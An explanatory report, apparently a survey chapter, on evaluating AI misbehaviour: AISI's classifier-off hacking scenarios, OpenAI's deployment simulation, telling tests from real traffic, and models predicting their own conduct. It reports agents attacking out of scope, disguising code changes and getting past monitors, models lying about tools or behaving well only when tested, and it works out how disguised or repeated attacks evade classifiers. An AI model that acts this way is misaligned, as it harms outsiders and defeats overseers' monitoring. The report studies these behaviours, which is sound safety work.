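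Anthropic says it is standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards its released models have. It also shared findings with AISI during the follow-up investigation and published its own analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour. OpenAI said it would review how it assesses testers' requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards. AISI plans tighter network controls and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. These measures would let it keep the classifiers off with less risk to outsiders.

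### From the unprotected rate to the protected one

Let A mean that the agent attempts an attack. With the classifiers on, the chance that an attack gets past them is

P(A given classifiers on) × P(miss given A and classifiers on).

AISI's 29.2% figure estimates P(A given classifiers off). Someone who multiplies it by a classifier's average miss rate assumes that the agent attempts attacks as often with the classifiers on as with them off, and that the classifier misses these attacks as often as it missed the attacks used to measure that rate.

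The second assumption fails if some attacks are harder to detect. Suppose a classifier misses 1% of plain attacks and 41% of disguised ones. If 10% of the attacks in the classifier's own test are disguised, its average miss rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%,

and multiplying by 29.2% gives a protected rate of 1.5%. But if the agent disguises half of its attacks, the miss rate for those attacks is 21%, and the protected rate is 6.1%, about four times as high.

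A difference like this is plausible, because Astra often gave misleading descriptions of its code changes that concealed their purpose. OpenAI also distinguishes misuse by people from unauthorised actions by a model, and a classifier's miss rate for misuse may not hold for unauthorised actions. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, in a separate incident, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions appear justified. The same reasoning can therefore lead a model to attack and help the attack escape detection.

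A classifier's miss rate per step can also differ from the chance that a whole attack gets through. If the classifier misses 20% of harmful steps and an attack needs five of them, the attack gets through only 0.03% of the time when the misses are independent (0.2^5), but 20% of the time when a disguise that works on one step works on all of them. Repeated attempts make success more likely. With a 5% miss rate, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of at least one success.

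The first assumption can fail in either direction. An agent might give up after a classifier blocks it. But the classifier might block permitted attacks on the simulated target, leaving the agent with no legitimate way to finish. AISI believes that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, so out-of-scope attacks could become more common. The 29.2% figure is an upper limit on the protected rate in these scenarios only if the classifiers never provoke such attacks.

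Souly and colleagues think it likely that OpenAI's safeguards would have blocked much of the behaviour, but they give no rate. Sending the recorded attacks through the classifiers would give an estimate of the share they miss. If the 29.2% came from 500 runs, there are 146 recorded attacks. If the classifiers stopped all 146, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 2%. Multiplying this by 29.2% gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the attack rate with safeguards on. The true bound would be higher, because several of the attacks come from the same scenario.

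AISI would have to rerun the scenarios with the classifiers on to learn what the agent would do after a classifier blocks it, because replaying recorded attacks cannot show this. Rerunning them would put no outsiders at risk, since the targets are simulated.

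## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour after release

AISI chose scenarios likely to bring out attacks, so its rates don't predict how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. To forecast that before a release, OpenAI takes conversations that people had with an older model and has the new model write the next reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes this method, called deployment simulation, and compares the forecasts with the models' behaviour after release.

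### Replaying conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
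4. Freeze the grader's instructions for each tracked behaviour, including any new ones that the audit found, then grade the replies and record the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, use the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The forecast estimates how often the next reply would have shown the behaviour if the new model, rather than the old one, had received these messages. Each reply is a fresh sample, so in Pearl's terms the forecast estimates the effect of an intervention. It does not reconstruct how any particular conversation would have gone.

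r(X → Y) is the new model X's elicitation probability averaged over conversations with the old model Y. The developer wants to know r(X), the rate when X serves its own users. The two are equal if X's users have the same mix of conversations as Y's users and the simulated environment affects X the same way the real product does.

Everything before the reply stays fixed, including earlier replies that the old model wrote. If the old model refused a request twice, the new model has to continue from those refusals, although it might have complied the first time. The simulation also stops after one reply, so it leaves out how the user would have reacted. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

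The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. It included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats, file attachments, business accounts, the API and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. People may prefer temporary chats for sensitive requests, so the rates could differ there.

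A GPT-5 grader looked for 20 behaviours, including hateful content, encouraging emotional dependence and inventing the results of tools. Because the same grader produced both the forecasts and the later measurements, the study tests how well the method predicts the grader's labels. If the grader wrongly flagged some harmless replies, the forecast and measured rates could match exactly and both be too high. OpenAI found errors of this kind in a different test, of GPT-5.5, where it traced a low score for hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

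### Predicting rises and falls

The researchers compared the simulation with a set of hard prompts that OpenAI already used before releases. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI built the set around real conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A developer could still hope that a model that does better on the hard prompts will also do better in use.

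The hard prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three changes of model, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the real rate of a kind rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremist content. No model failed on any of those prompts, so they showed no change, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. That is reasonable, because a test that every model passes is a poor guide to change, but it makes the 38-point gap depend heavily on one category. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. When the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the hard prompts in 9.

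The hard prompts were especially poor predictors of how often the model would help with non-violent crime. GPT-5.4 failed on none of them. The researchers used the results of three earlier models to convert that result into a rate for real use, and got 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. A new model can handle the prompts that earlier models failed on and still fail on others that nobody collected.

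### A forecast of no change

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the forecasts with the simple assumption that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with GPT-5.2. The table shows eight of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
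| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse than that of assuming no change (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). If a behaviour occurs in a share f of replies and the forecast is p, the score is

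−[f log p + (1 − f) log(1 − p)],

and a lower score is better. This measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were right. It gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones, so the result depends largely on a few categories. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have won overall. Without lying about tools, its greatest success, it would have lost by much more.

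The simulation was most useful for the behaviours whose rates changed most. Measured by the ratio between the forecast and the real rate, it was more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers want warning of large changes, which an assumption of no change can never give. But they don't know in advance which rates will change, and last month's figure is usually the better forecast for those that stay about the same.

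The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and real rates, across 60 combinations of a behaviour and a release. Some behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, so any method that roughly identifies the common ones will get a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the correlation works out at 0.88, while reusing the GPT-5.2 rates gives 0.87.

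The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. These were not significantly more accurate than either the assumption of no change or the hard prompts. After the release, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results used to check them. The April forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

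The April forecasts beat the hard prompts (p = 0.006), but the advantage shrank (p = 0.047) when the researchers fixed an error in their calculation for the hard prompts, which they found after seeing the results. They no longer describe that comparison as confirmatory. They also corrected a copying error that had made the assumption of no change look worse for fabricated facts. Because the forecasts were registered, readers can see how much these revisions matter.

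The improved simulation was not better for every behaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI published an estimate that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. It expected fewer in real use, where other safeguards also operate. The study later measured 63.4 per 100,000. If the two figures are comparable, the published estimate was too low, but closer than the revised forecast of 36.5.

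### Why calculator hacking was 21 times too low

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later used that model to replay older conversations, their automated audit found the behaviour, so they could have discovered it before the release. This shows the method can reveal a new kind of failure, but the evidence is limited to one fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about.

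Predictions of its frequency were much less accurate. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. Chance cannot explain the gap. If the forecast came from about 200,000 conversations, it was based on about three cases, and the real rate would have produced about 70.

The researchers divide such errors into two parts by running another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replies to conversations from its own users. Its rate, r(5.4 → 5.4), differs from the forecast only in the conversations, and from the real rate only in the environment. So

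forecast / real rate = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first factor is the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations, and the second is the effect of the simulated environment. These effects can partly cancel. Suppose the forecast is 20, the second simulation gives 40 and the real rate is 30. Using GPT-5.2's conversations halved the estimate and the simulated environment raised it by a third, so the forecast is only a third too low.

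The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for any of the 20 behaviours would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it. If so, later forecasts should be better, but the study does not test this on a new release.

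A developer can partly check the simulated environment before release by having the old model reply to its own users' conversations and comparing its simulated rate of misbehaviour with its known real rate. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 in the simulation and 56.0 in real use. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion would have changed it from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the real 63.4. But the same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content less accurate, so the environment evidently did not affect both models in the same way.

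The age of the conversations also matters. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, and the researchers measured GPT-5.4's real rates from 12 to 26 March. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. The researchers therefore think that using only the most recent conversations might have worked better, although system prompt updates during each model's release may explain some of the variation.

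### Telling tests from real traffic

Because the replayed conversations come from real ones, they contain few signs of a test. To measure this, the researchers used GPT-5.2 transcripts from real conversations, replayed conversations and conventional tests. They used a separate GPT-5.2 call to classify each complete transcript as real traffic or an evaluation. Two other monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how others are overseeing or grading it.

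| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector calls the transcript an evaluation | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the rates for replayed and real conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of each other. If a model behaved well only when it thought it was being tested, and it recognised tests as accurately as this detector, it would behave well in almost every conventional test but in only about 1 real conversation in 19. Replayed conversations would be much more likely than conventional tests to expose such a model. These rates don't show how far recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, which the suppression experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 addressed.

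The detector may have relied partly on the type of task to tell tests from real conversations. Its reasoning cited exam-style questions and requests to create a file called "solution.py". The real conversations came from ChatGPT and excluded the coding agent, so the study doesn't show how often the detector would mistake real coding work for a test. Many of its errors on real conversations involved schoolwork or people informally trying out the model, both of which resemble tests.

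A detector prompted to look for a test may detect signs that a model working on the task misses. The 98.9% is therefore closer to a measure of how recognisable the tests are than of how often the model recognised them.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent is harder to simulate than a chatbot because it may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and contact other services. Those files may have changed by the time of the replay, and letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the damage that the forecast is meant to predict.

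The researchers therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own employees. They gave the simulator four resources:

- the original transcript, so that a repeated call gets the same response
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- a database of earlier tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

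They then showed a GPT-5.4 judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra resources, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four resources, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is good evidence that the simulated responses look realistic to that judge. It is weaker evidence about misbehaviour, because a judge might overlook a small difference, such as a missing permission error, that changes what the agent does next. For a more direct check, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo OpenAI employees' tasks with simulated tools, and found misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 on these tasks, but report no real rates to compare them with.

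OpenAI has since used such a simulation to compare newer models. It reports that in more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not conflict with AISI's opposite result, because employees' coding tasks probably contain few situations like those in AISI's hacking scenarios.

### Using public conversations instead

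Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, the public collection used in earlier tests of rare behaviour. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when people shared them in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three newer models each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

Rates estimated from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those estimated from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, which is significantly better than chance but not accurate enough to rely on for a single comparison. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When the grader could not see it, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but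 the increase was not statistically significant.

Some of the error comes from the sample size. If a behaviour appears five times in 100,000 conversations, the Wilson interval for its true rate runs from about 2 to 12 per 100,000. OpenAI also points out that people who agreed to publish their conversations may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that people's use of AI has probably changed since then.

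### Failures too rare to replay

The automated audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. To calculate what this rules out, the researchers assumed that the audit detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur 20 times on average, and has only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten unknown behaviours at least this common, the chance of missing one or more of them is no more than 5%. The assumption about detection is the weak point, because calculator hacking is the only new behaviour the audit is known to have caught.

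Much rarer failures can still be serious. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 = 9.5%.

Having a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would require sampling about 30 million. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, that failure would occur about 100 times a week. The researchers suggest choosing conversations that are more likely to go wrong and correcting for the choice afterwards, much as importance sampling does for outputs. Another option is to extrapolate from the highest elicitation probabilities. But neither method can predict a failure that depends on a new tool or ability if none of the old conversations would lead the model to use it.

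### Asking the model what it would do

When there are no suitable conversations to replay, a developer could describe a situation to the model and ask how it would behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether the answers are accurate. They used nine evaluations and nine models, and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning. Each evaluation has many conditions. For example, one evaluation tests whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and each of its conditions is a school or university subject.

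The researchers measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition and asked the model to predict those rates. They then calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates to test whether the model could identify the conditions in which it was more likely to misbehave.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
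| Its answer about itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | 0.53 |

When the model was given only a description of the situation, its predictions were nearly worthless. Showing it the exact questions helped, but asking it about AI agents in general gave predictions about as accurate as asking it about itself. The predictions seem to reflect something of how AI assistants behave in general and very little of how they differ from one another. Larger models did not clearly predict better, though the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a small improvement. These correlations can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.91 because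 they concern differences within one kind of behaviour, not between common and rare kinds.

Other models' behaviour predicts a model's own behaviour well only where models behave alike. The correlation between the two was 0.89 for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, but −0.09 for breaking a company's rules while working as a customer service agent. Self-knowledge would be most useful in the second case, where models differ most, but the models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of only 0.11 with their actual behaviour, even when they were given the exact questions.

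The answers were also too favourable. For harmful behaviours, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer under pressure, but its measured rate varied between subjects. A model's statement that it would not do something harmful is therefore little reassurance. Training a model on records of its own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before the training.

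Blandfort and Pawar also tried writing new scenarios from the same descriptions and measuring what the model did in them. This took more resources than asking and predicted the original rates poorly, with an average correlation of 0.14. The correlation was much higher, at 0.56, for the family of tests that includes the blackmail scenario. Scenarios that seem similar to the person or program writing them can produce quite different behaviour, so an evaluator needs to check whether results from one set of scenarios apply to another before relying on them.

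### Predicting from a measured trait

Psychologists often measure a trait, such as caution, in some situations and use it to predict behaviour in new ones. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) adapt this idea to language models in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They start from item response theory, a family of statistical models in which greater ability always makes success on a test question more likely. Traits differ from abilities because both too much and too little of a trait can lead to a bad choice.

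One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious model takes the certain $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Each question therefore has an ideal band, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, on a scale that usually runs from −3 to 3. A model whose trait has the value θ chooses well with probability

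A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

The slope a determines how sharply success falls off outside the band, and A makes the probability equal to one in the middle. In the example, the band for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. The method increases the basic slope from 1 to 1.65 for a band of this width. A model at 0 then chooses the best option about 90% of the time, and a more cautious model at 2 does so 17% of the time. A tester can estimate θ from about 250 simple questions, then have a language model work out the band for a new situation and calculate the probability there.

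That would use a measured trait to predict behaviour in an untested situation, but the evidence that it works is still limited. The researchers trained a program to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, first from 18 ratings of the abilities the question requires, then from those ratings plus ratings of the relevant traits. They measured accuracy as the chance that the program ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, which is 50% for guessing. Adding the trait ratings raised this chance by an average of 1.9 percentage points on benchmarks left out of the program's training, but made no significant difference on new questions from benchmarks used in training.

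Those ratings all describe the questions and do not include the model's own θ. The result therefore shows that it helps to know which traits a question calls for, but it does not directly show that a trait measured in one setting predicts behaviour in another. The benchmarks were tests such as the LSAT, a law school admission exam, so the program predicted wrong answers rather than misconduct.

The measured trait, θ, also depends on the system prompt. When Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed models to be more or less cautious, θ usually moved as instructed. This suggests that the method measures something real, but a value of θ measured under one system prompt may not apply under another. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate likewise did not carry over from one system prompt to another.

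In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to 28 traits, including altruism and the need for power, with more than 8,000 questions. They have not yet used it to measure any model. To check the bands, they had one language model write each question for an intended band and another judge the band without seeing the first model's answer. The two agreed exactly on 30.5% of questions and came within one level at both ends on 83.2%. Since θ is estimated from these bands, an error of one level could noticeably change the prediction. In the example above, moving the upper limit from 1 to 2 would raise the cautious model's chance of choosing well from 17% to about 52%.
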